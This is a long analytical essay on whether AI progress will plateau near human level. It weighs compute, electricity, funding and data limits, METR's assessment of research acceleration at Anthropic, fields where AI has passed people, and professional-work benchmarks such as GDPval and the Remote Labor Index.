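In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how many arithmetic operations a single training run could use in 2030, considering one limit at a time. The last column compares each estimate with a run of 10²⁶ operations.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in operations | Multiple of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 |
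| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 9,000 |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 20,000 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ | 300,000 |

Electricity is the tightest limit in these middle estimates, though their margins are wide. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, about the output of 4 to 16 large nuclear reactors.

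Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家. If training runs started at 10²⁶ operations and grew fivefold every year, they would reach the electricity limit in a little under five years, around the end of 2031. A company that already trains larger models would reach it sooner. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as utilities added power.

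### Money

Epoch AI's September 2025 report on AI in 2030 concluded that computing could keep growing until then, but that investment would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies can raise that much only if investors expect the revenue to follow.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026. That is 81-fold growth when annualized, compared with a longer-term trend of about tenfold a year. Some of this growth came from taking customers from OpenAI, and Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up the pace once it has most of the market.

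An AI company's revenue can't grow tenfold a year for long. If a company with revenue of $50 billion kept growing at that rate, its revenue would exceed American GDP within three years. Revenue growth therefore has to slow well before the end of 2031, and spending on chips will probably slow with it unless investors accept larger losses. This is one of the few slowdowns in AI's growth that we can date with simple arithmetic, though it is a slowdown in spending rather than in what AI can do.

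### Training data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public internet held about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that AI companies would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, equal to about an eighth of Epoch's estimate.

Running out of text would slow AI progress less than running out of electricity, because companies have substitutes for text. They can train models on images and video, reuse the same text several times, or have existing models write new text. Reinforcement learning also produces its own data, but mainly in fields where a program can check the answers. A shortage of human-written text could therefore slow progress in law or nursing long before it slowed progress in programming.

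### Better algorithms

Chips and data matter less if companies can get the same result with less of both. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, makes the same point in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* and adds that progress may speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

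Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold a year. If training runs also grow fourfold a year, roughly their pace before the pause, the combined effect is equivalent to a 24-fold annual increase in computing, with algorithms accounting for 56 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms must have accounted for a larger share of Anthropic's progress in 2026, given how small most of its training runs were.

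Nobody knows how efficient training can become. A teenager has learned to speak well from perhaps a hundred million words, while Qwen3 was trained on hundreds of thousands of times as much text. That comparison suggests training could become much more efficient, though the teenager started with a brain already shaped by evolution.

Chips remain important even as algorithms improve, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

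### Was the recent speed a one-off?

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Time horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were growing about tenfold a year when the post was written. The post attributes the difference to reinforcement learning.

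Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the 1 by ten raises the total by only 9 percent. Another tenfold increase brings the total to 200, which is still feasible. A third brings it to 1,100, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole supply of chips. If progress depends on the percentage growth of reinforcement learning, it speeds up while that growth requires little extra computing and slows down afterwards.

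This fits the record up to early 2026 well. Epoch AI found in April that reasoning models, which companies train this way, had caused the acceleration on three of its four measures.

However, the slowdown had not arrived by November, when Fable 5.2 set its record on the ECI. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pretraining. So at least one company had used up the easy growth in reinforcement learning more than a year before Fable 5.2's record. Most other companies keep their figures secret.

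Progress may have continued because a second source, pretraining, took over. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* dates the revival of OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3, after almost three years of little change. The one-off explanation could therefore be right about reinforcement learning and still wrong about AI as a whole, because when S-curves stack, one can level off while another keeps rising. The explanation's forecast also has another year to run.

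### When AI does the research

Companies now use AI to find better algorithms, which could make progress self-reinforcing. A standard equation from growth economics shows when this would happen. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation.

g = k · R / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of A, R is the amount of research, and k is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they never do, and if β is 1, each doubling of A doubles the research needed to raise A by a given percentage.

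The growth rate rises when R grows faster than A^β and falls when it grows more slowly. With n for the growth rate of research, this gives

percentage change in g per year = n − β · g

If a company increases its researchers and chips by a constant percentage each year, g settles at n/β, where the two terms cancel, and algorithms improve exponentially. If the company stops adding them, n is zero and g falls each year.

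AI changes the result because better algorithms then increase the amount of research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

R = L^0.55 · C^0.45

L is research labour, whether people or AI systems do it, and C is the computing available for experiments. Suppose AI does all the labour on a fixed number of chips, and that better algorithms make models cheaper to run as well as to train. Each doubling of A then doubles L but leaves C unchanged. Research grows at 0.55 times g, so

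percentage change in g per year = (0.55 − β) · g

Growth speeds up if β is below 0.55 and slows down if β is above it. If experiments needed no computing, the threshold would be 1. Scarce computing for experiments therefore makes runaway growth much harder, because even a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain. If β is 1, that pace would fall to 2.7-fold a year after one year and 1.4-fold after five. If β is 0.3, it would rise to 26-fold a year after one year and become infinite after about 2.2 years, so something outside the equation would have to stop the acceleration.

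Adding chips can sustain growth even when β is high. If the number of chips doubles every year and β is 1, efficiency growth settles at about 4.7-fold a year for as long as the doubling continues.

The equation can also produce an S-curve. A score such as the ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of A, so its slope depends on g. At first, people do most of the research and the score rises steadily. As AI takes over more of the work, the score rises faster. If the supply of chips then stops growing and β is above 0.55, the score rises more and more slowly. It never goes flat unless there is also a limit to how efficient algorithms can be.

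Whether growth runs away therefore depends on β, and evidence from other fields is mixed. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing by about 35 percent a year. That implies a β of about 0.2, low enough for runaway growth if AI algorithms behave like chips. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated a β of about 3, which points against it.

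In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips, so any improvement has to come from better methods. They cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 between May 2024 and January 2025, a 15-fold gain, but the record was still above two minutes that autumn. Contestants seem to have found the easy ideas first. The contest isn't typical of AI research, since its target never changes and some tricks that help a small model may do nothing for a large one. But because it is public, METR could use it in April 2026 to separate people's contributions from those of AI agents, which outsiders can't do for the work inside an AI company.

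### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and of spending on computing, and internal surveys, and they held about fifteen interviews.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

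According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this surprised METR's own team. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

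METR did not see evidence that algorithms, computing or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. This is the most direct evidence available against an imminent plateau, because METR had access to the company's records. But it covers only the period to autumn 2027, and "soon" here means by the end of 2031. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

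Outsiders can't check any of this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. McCandlish defends the decision in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks, which an economist would need to estimate β.

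### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about this figure. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the computing Anthropic uses for experiments. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, the company has good reason to double that computing as well, so that they can test twice as many ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, labour then accounts for 55 percent of the resulting speed-up and computing for 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent is split in the same way, AI accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and experimental computing for 36 percent.

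The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could get more computing at a constant price. If each additional chip cost more than the last, the company would have bought fewer, and more of the progress would be due to AI. Tadepalli calculates that the price of additional computing would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling to restore METR's figure. That seems steep, but chips were scarce in 2026, and Anthropic could also have been reluctant to divert them from paying customers.

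Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers don't settle the matter. Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them quickly in informal polls. Kwa (2026) instead notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

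Greenblatt's formula requires 3.5 times as much research labour to double the pace of progress if computing for experiments stays the same. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was already as useful as making every employee work four times as fast. That judgement is about Mythos, and Anthropic's staff have since had better models. But anyone who shares it, and accepts that the pace of progress has doubled, has reason to think that extra computing contributed to the doubling.

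OpenAI also attributes only a smaller part of its 2026 gains in pretraining to automation, although a footnote to its *Perplexity and Intelligence* adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because AI has already produced one in mathematics and deep learning researchers have a long history of missing simple ideas for years. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Mathematicians can prove theorems without a data centre, so the limits on computing power that could hold back AI research hardly apply to his example.

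How long the acceleration can last depends partly on how much of it came from AI's own work and how much from additional chips. If AI's work caused most of it, better models could sustain it even if the supply of chips grew slowly. If almost half came from additional chips, a shortage of electricity or money would limit research as well as training runs.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also slow progress deliberately. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

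On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The difference is plausible because only the large training run is delayed. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, six more weeks of research would make the delayed run about 23 percent more efficient, so the later model would also be better.

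Anthropic is also trying to slow the feedback loop itself. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its three most recent internal models finished training between July and October, about six weeks apart. At that rate, researchers would go without the newest model for about a third of the time, but they could still use the previous one, which limits the effect.

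Stronger limits would have to cover several companies and restrict the right input. Under Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on pretraining loss, companies could still put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warns. A cap on the size of training runs would not cover many of the strongest models, since most Claude models of 2026 needed so little computing. Tadepalli's analysis supports restricting the computing that companies use for research. In the growth equation, such a limit would hold C down, and the more AI researchers a company had, the more its pace would depend on that computing.

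A limit of this kind could make progress level off well below what the technology allows. The plateau would look much like a technical ceiling on a chart, but progress could resume as soon as companies or governments lifted the limit.

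## Fields in which machines have already passed people

The mirror argument needs AI to level off below human performance. In some single fields machines caught up with people years ago, so we can check whether they slowed down when they got there. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, an early survey by a research group that studies the future of AI, found that machines generally took decades to climb from the bottom of the human range to the top. The group's case studies give these dates:

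| Field | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Spotting diabetic eye disease | 1996 (nearly expert) | 2016 | 20 |
| Recognizing images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are rough. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the 1998 date partly on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The professional whom DeepMind's system beat in 2018 seems to have ranked only 13th that season. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, estimates that the crossing took about ten years, although the first and last systems are 20 years apart.

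In the table, only image recognition fits the claim that the climb takes years rather than decades. But the table mostly measures the whole climb from beginner level, and AI is already well past that level in much computer work. General AI may also improve faster than game programs did. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, notes that chess programs gained 30 to 60 points of Elo, the standard chess rating, from each doubling of computing power. Grace guessed from the loose link between brain size and intelligence that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. At that rate, seven doublings would cover the 2,000 points between a beginner and a world champion, compared with 33 to 67 at the rate of chess programs. Grace calls the calculation very rough.

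The table also leaves out fields where machines have made little progress. AI Impacts' survey, from around 2015, cites a roboticist's estimate that robots' ability to grasp objects had come less than 1 percent of the way to human level in 20 years. So the table can show that some ceilings are above human level, but not how common such ceilings are.

### Whether progress slowed at human level

Progress in computer chess did not slow after programs passed human level. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program had a rating of about 800 in 1957. It reached 2,902 in 2006, passing Garry Kasparov's 2,851, and 3,558 in 2020. Programs gained about 43 points a year on the way to human level and 47 a year afterwards. According to newer figures from METR, the free chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 points a year since 2013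 from better software alone.

The rating has no maximum, but the score against a human opponent does. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player's expected score against a given opponent also follows a logistic curve as the player's rating rises. If human and machine ratings are comparable, the best program of 2006 would have scored 57 percent against Kasparov, and the best program of 2020 would have scored 98 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. A plot of these scores would show progress flattening not far above human level, but only because scores can't exceed 100 percent.

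Progress in image recognition seemed to slow down. In the ImageNet contest, where a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows, the best error rate fell from 15.3 percent in 2012 to 4.5 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained person. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports slower gains after that, and *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) had already described a flattening around human accuracy.

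The arithmetic of error rates explains at least part of this. Freedom to Tinker (2018) describes AI's error rate as falling exponentially and crossing a constant human rate. From 2012 to 2015, errors on ImageNet fell by about a third each year, for a total drop of almost 11 percentage points. Three more years at the same pace would have brought them down to 1.3 percent, a further drop of only 3 points.

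A system that does well on a test may also do less well in daily work. Google's 2016 system for diabetic eye disease matched eight eye specialists. But Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven systems on 311,604 images from American veterans. The systems caught between 51 and 86 percent of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

### Ceilings set by the task

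Any careful adult can force a draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine, however capable, could beat them. Draughts leaves machines only a little more room to outperform people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) recounts that the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994, before illness forced Tinsley to withdraw. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Tinsley's six draws were therefore already the best result that perfect play guarantees, though a program could still improve at beating weaker players.

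The atmosphere limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual limit of two weeks to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. Smaller errors grow faster, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the last. The paper cites an estimate that measurements ten times as accurate would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days in total, whereas they would add more than 16 days if errors of every size doubled every five days.

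Forecasts are still well below that ceiling. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an advance that used to take about a decade. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by as much as 30 percent at five days, but only matched the official forecasts of their strength.

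Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, attributes this difficulty to a shortage of detailed data from the open ocean, where much of a storm's growth occurs. This limits what AI can learn, but better satellites could reduce the shortage.

According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, the centre in 2026 added DeepMind's model to some of the tools its forecasters use to make the official forecasts. So the model beat people who could already consult it. The centre's forecasts were steadier, however. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's predicted track jumped back and forth while the centre's moved gradually east. That steadiness matters to anyone deciding whether to evacuate an island.

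The two-week ceiling is now in dispute. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of 732 past forecasts until the results matched what had happened. Errors at ten days fell by 86 percent, and in a subset with longer adjustments some skill lasted beyond 30 days. Forecasters can't use this method to predict future weather, because it requires knowing the outcome. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another model, the improvement was at most 21 percent, so much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's faults.

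Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out the small, fast motions that cause it. This seems to make the models more accurate but ill-suited to testing the limit that the butterfly effect is supposed to place on how far ahead weather can be forecast.

### Proof, physics and persuasion

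AI progress in mathematical proof has not levelled off near human ability. In July 2024 a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025 mathematicians tried another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 research problems. It slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

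In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. It made progress on a related problem, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

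Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it that November. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day, using several checking programs. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

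The number of results AI has produced is stronger evidence that it has passed mathematicians than the Riemann hypothesis is. Alpöge chose the approach to the hypothesis, and Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft without AI, which others are still checking. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. That month its AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponentially long to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers found simpler versions within days.

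In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers were first counted as wrong but turned out to be correct, because the human solutions contained errors. The problems were well defined and had definite answers, so the result doesn't show that AI can choose which calculations are worth doing.

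Hackenburg and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in June 2026 that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

### Where discoveries have sped up

A famous result can be a one-off, so METR looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery. Its August 2026 study covers only public discoveries, and AI agents collected the data.

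The rate rose most sharply in computer security. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much internet traffic, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. The number of flaws in more serious categories grew less, as did the number that attackers are known to have used, though records of attacks can lag behind the attacks themselves.

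METR found a likely but smaller acceleration in mathematics. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, but in 2026 AI had helped solve only three problems from the well-known lists METR checked. The study predates the results of September to November, so it probably understates the change.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimization. It tracked seven measures, including the speed of training small AI models, the strength of Stockfish and the best proven bound on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices. METR calls the lack of a clear acceleration somewhat puzzling, because in January a simple AI system improved on the best known results in five optimization problems. AI companies may be keeping such discoveries secret, or people may have spent far more on looking for security flaws than on optimization.

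### Human text as a ceiling

The best reason to expect AI progress to level off near human ability is that language models learn to predict what people write. Where people usually make a mistake, a model gets a better training score by predicting the mistake than by giving the right answer. A perfect predictor would therefore write like its sources and know no more than they did. This looked like a fair description of existing models in April 2025. METR quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said at the time that models had memorized basically every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery.

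An AI that learns only from people can sometimes outperform each of them. For example, researchers usually judge systems that detect diabetic eye disease against the pooled opinion of several doctors, and a system that reproduces that opinion will be right more often than the typical doctor in the group.

Training by trial and checking removes the ceiling more thoroughly, because the model learns from what works instead of from what people did. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes the classic case. AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player in May 2017. Five months later, a version that had learned only by playing against itself won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

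DeepMind applied the same idea to proofs. For its Olympiad system it translated about a million problems into Lean, as ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* explains, and the system learned by attempting them and having Lean check the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

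1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts. The proof checker Lean identifies the valid proof, which would otherwise be lost among thousands of invalid ones. Training on that proof makes the model more likely to take similar steps next time.

Human text still helps, because the method fails if p is zero. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics only after OpenAI upgraded to a base model that was better at predicting text.

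The reply is weaker against the abstraction barrier, the idea that AI can't form concepts people haven't already formed. Mathematicians had valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need new mathematics. Claude's proof is so long and rough that they can't yet tell whether it contains any.

### From checkable answers to most tasks

A computer can check some kinds of work in seconds or hours, including proofs, chess games, calculations with known answers, security flaws that a program can demonstrate, and code with good tests. Checking a weather forecast or a sales pitch takes more time or effort, because someone has to wait for the weather or ask the customer. For a lesson plan, a legal strategy, a new drug or a choice of research topic, the outcome may take years to appear and depend on many other things.

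Machines have passed people mostly at tasks whose results are easy to check. The optimization results suggest that easy checking isn't enough by itself, since anyone can measure whether a program runs faster. A measurable target can also encourage cheating. For example, METR mentions a claimed record for training an image-recognition model that may have relied on exploiting the contest's rules.

Even a proof can be only partly checked by machine. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* points out that Lean confirms the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person must check that this statement matches the real problem. Alpöge admits to not yet fully understanding the proof, so someone still has to explain it.

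AI's results in these fields show that it doesn't have to stop at human level just because people built it or wrote its training data. But the ceiling may not be above human level for most paid tasks. For it to be, other work would have to be easy to check, or skills would have to carry over from mathematics and code. Understanding AI says these skills may carry over poorly, in which case models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions ranking AI and people on a single scale of intelligence. If no such scale exists, success at proofs doesn't mean AI is better than people at everything they find easier.

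The persuasion result is some evidence that AI can also be strong at tasks a computer can't check. METR's November tests are evidence against this, because AI did much worse on research tasks that depend on judgement. Many jobs include both kinds of work. An accountant, for example, prepares figures that a program can check and also gives advice that it can't, such as whether a client should buy a company.

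## Tests of AI against people on paid work

AI is far ahead of people at some paid tasks and far behind at others, so no single curve can describe its progress. Each task has its own ceiling, human level and growth rate. AI therefore passes people at different times on different tasks, and on some it may never pass them.

"AI will outperform people at most tasks" is therefore a claim about the share of tasks whose crossing date has passed. That share can't exceed the share of tasks on which AI's ceiling is above human level. It also depends on how we count tasks, as an imaginary company with five tasks shows.

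| Task | Share of the company's wages | AI passes people in |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting customers' emails | 5% | 2024 |
| Writing product descriptions | 5% | 2025 |
| Checking invoices | 10% | 2026 |
| Negotiating with suppliers | 35% | 2030 |
| Repairing machines | 45% | never |

At the end of 2026, AI leads at three of the five tasks, or 60 percent, but those tasks account for only 20 percent of wages. AI's share passes 50 percent in 2026 if tasks count equally and in 2030 if they are weighted by wages, but it never reaches 100 percent by either measure.

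Counting every task equally is also a problem because there is no standard definition of a single task. If the company lists the repair of each of its ten machines as a separate task, AI's share in 2026 drops from 60 percent to 21 percent, though the work hasn't changed. Weighting tasks by wages or working hours avoids this.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes these from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, it covers the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60 percent of their tasks are digital.

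Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

For the published results, experts in each task's occupation compared AI's work with a human expert's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognizable styles and Grok's work sometimes included its name. The graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time.

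Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round. Graders rated 47.6 percent of its work at least as good as the human's. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for its own GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83 percent for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

AI is ahead when it wins more comparisons than it loses. A score above 50 percent doesn't guarantee that, because these figures count ties as successes. Opus 4.1 lost 52.4 percent of its comparisons, so it was behind even if it won all the rest. GPT-5.4 lost 17 percent, so it was ahead unless about two thirds or more of its comparisons were ties. AI had probably passed experienced professionals on tasks of this kind by early 2026.

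But GDPval leaves out much of those professionals' work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical tasks, tasks that require talking to other people, and tasks that rely on specialized commercial software or unwritten knowledge. They also gave the models all the background they needed, whereas finding out what a client wants can be a large part of an office job. The models performed worse when given less background.

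Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little under 30 percent of American wages, so even a perfect score would not show that AI outperforms people at most paid work.

### The Remote Labor Index

A second test, published the same month, gave a very different result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought examples of finished work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added a few projects from elsewhere. The test contains 240 complete projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 29 hours and $633.

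An AI agent receives the client's brief and input files and must deliver the whole project. Human evaluators count the result as a success only if it is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time.

The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or about six of them. By July 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, but its rate would still be 14.6 percent if it had failed all the rest.

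Better models account for only part of the jump. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that the agents now included a second AI that acted as a demanding client, inspecting the work and sending it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, which was three times its rivals' budget but less than the median freelancer charged.

The item response formula can be used to project this pace forward roughly. Between October and July, the number of successes per failure rose about 7.5-fold, from 0.026 to 0.19. If it kept multiplying at that rate, agents would succeed on half of the projects around February 2027. This forecast isn't very reliable, because it uses only two scores and the first depends on six projects. But a score of 16 percent is near the bottom of a test's S-curve, where rapid gains are normal, so the low score isn't evidence that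 AI will remain unable to do most of this work for long.

### Why the two tests disagree

The scoring rules explain less of the gap between the two tests' results than one might expect. Both tests measure whether AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, although the Remote Labor Index also considers client acceptance.

新智元 reports that projects that took freelancers longer were not generally harder for AI. In programming, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI, and METR's time horizon relies on that pattern.

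The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. The freelance projects often require a 3D model, a video or a technical drawing, so the agent has to operate graphical software and notice when something looks wrong. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model it had made was still flawed.

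The same weakness makes AI a poor judge of this work. When researchers tried replacing the human evaluators with AI, the AI ranked the models correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

Neither test is a fair sample of computer work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with people, but they also left out back-end programming, one of the things AI does best. Suppose AI matches or beats people on 83 percent of tasks like GDPval's and 16 percent of tasks like the freelance projects. AI would then match or beat people on half of all computer tasks only if slightly more than half of those tasks were like GDPval's. Nobody has measured that share, and both scores are out of date.

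### Work that an employer would accept

AI-written code can get a passing score and still be far from acceptable. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 changes written by AI for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

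Even after this correction, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some were clumsily written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the original problem. Across five models, the adjusted approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score.

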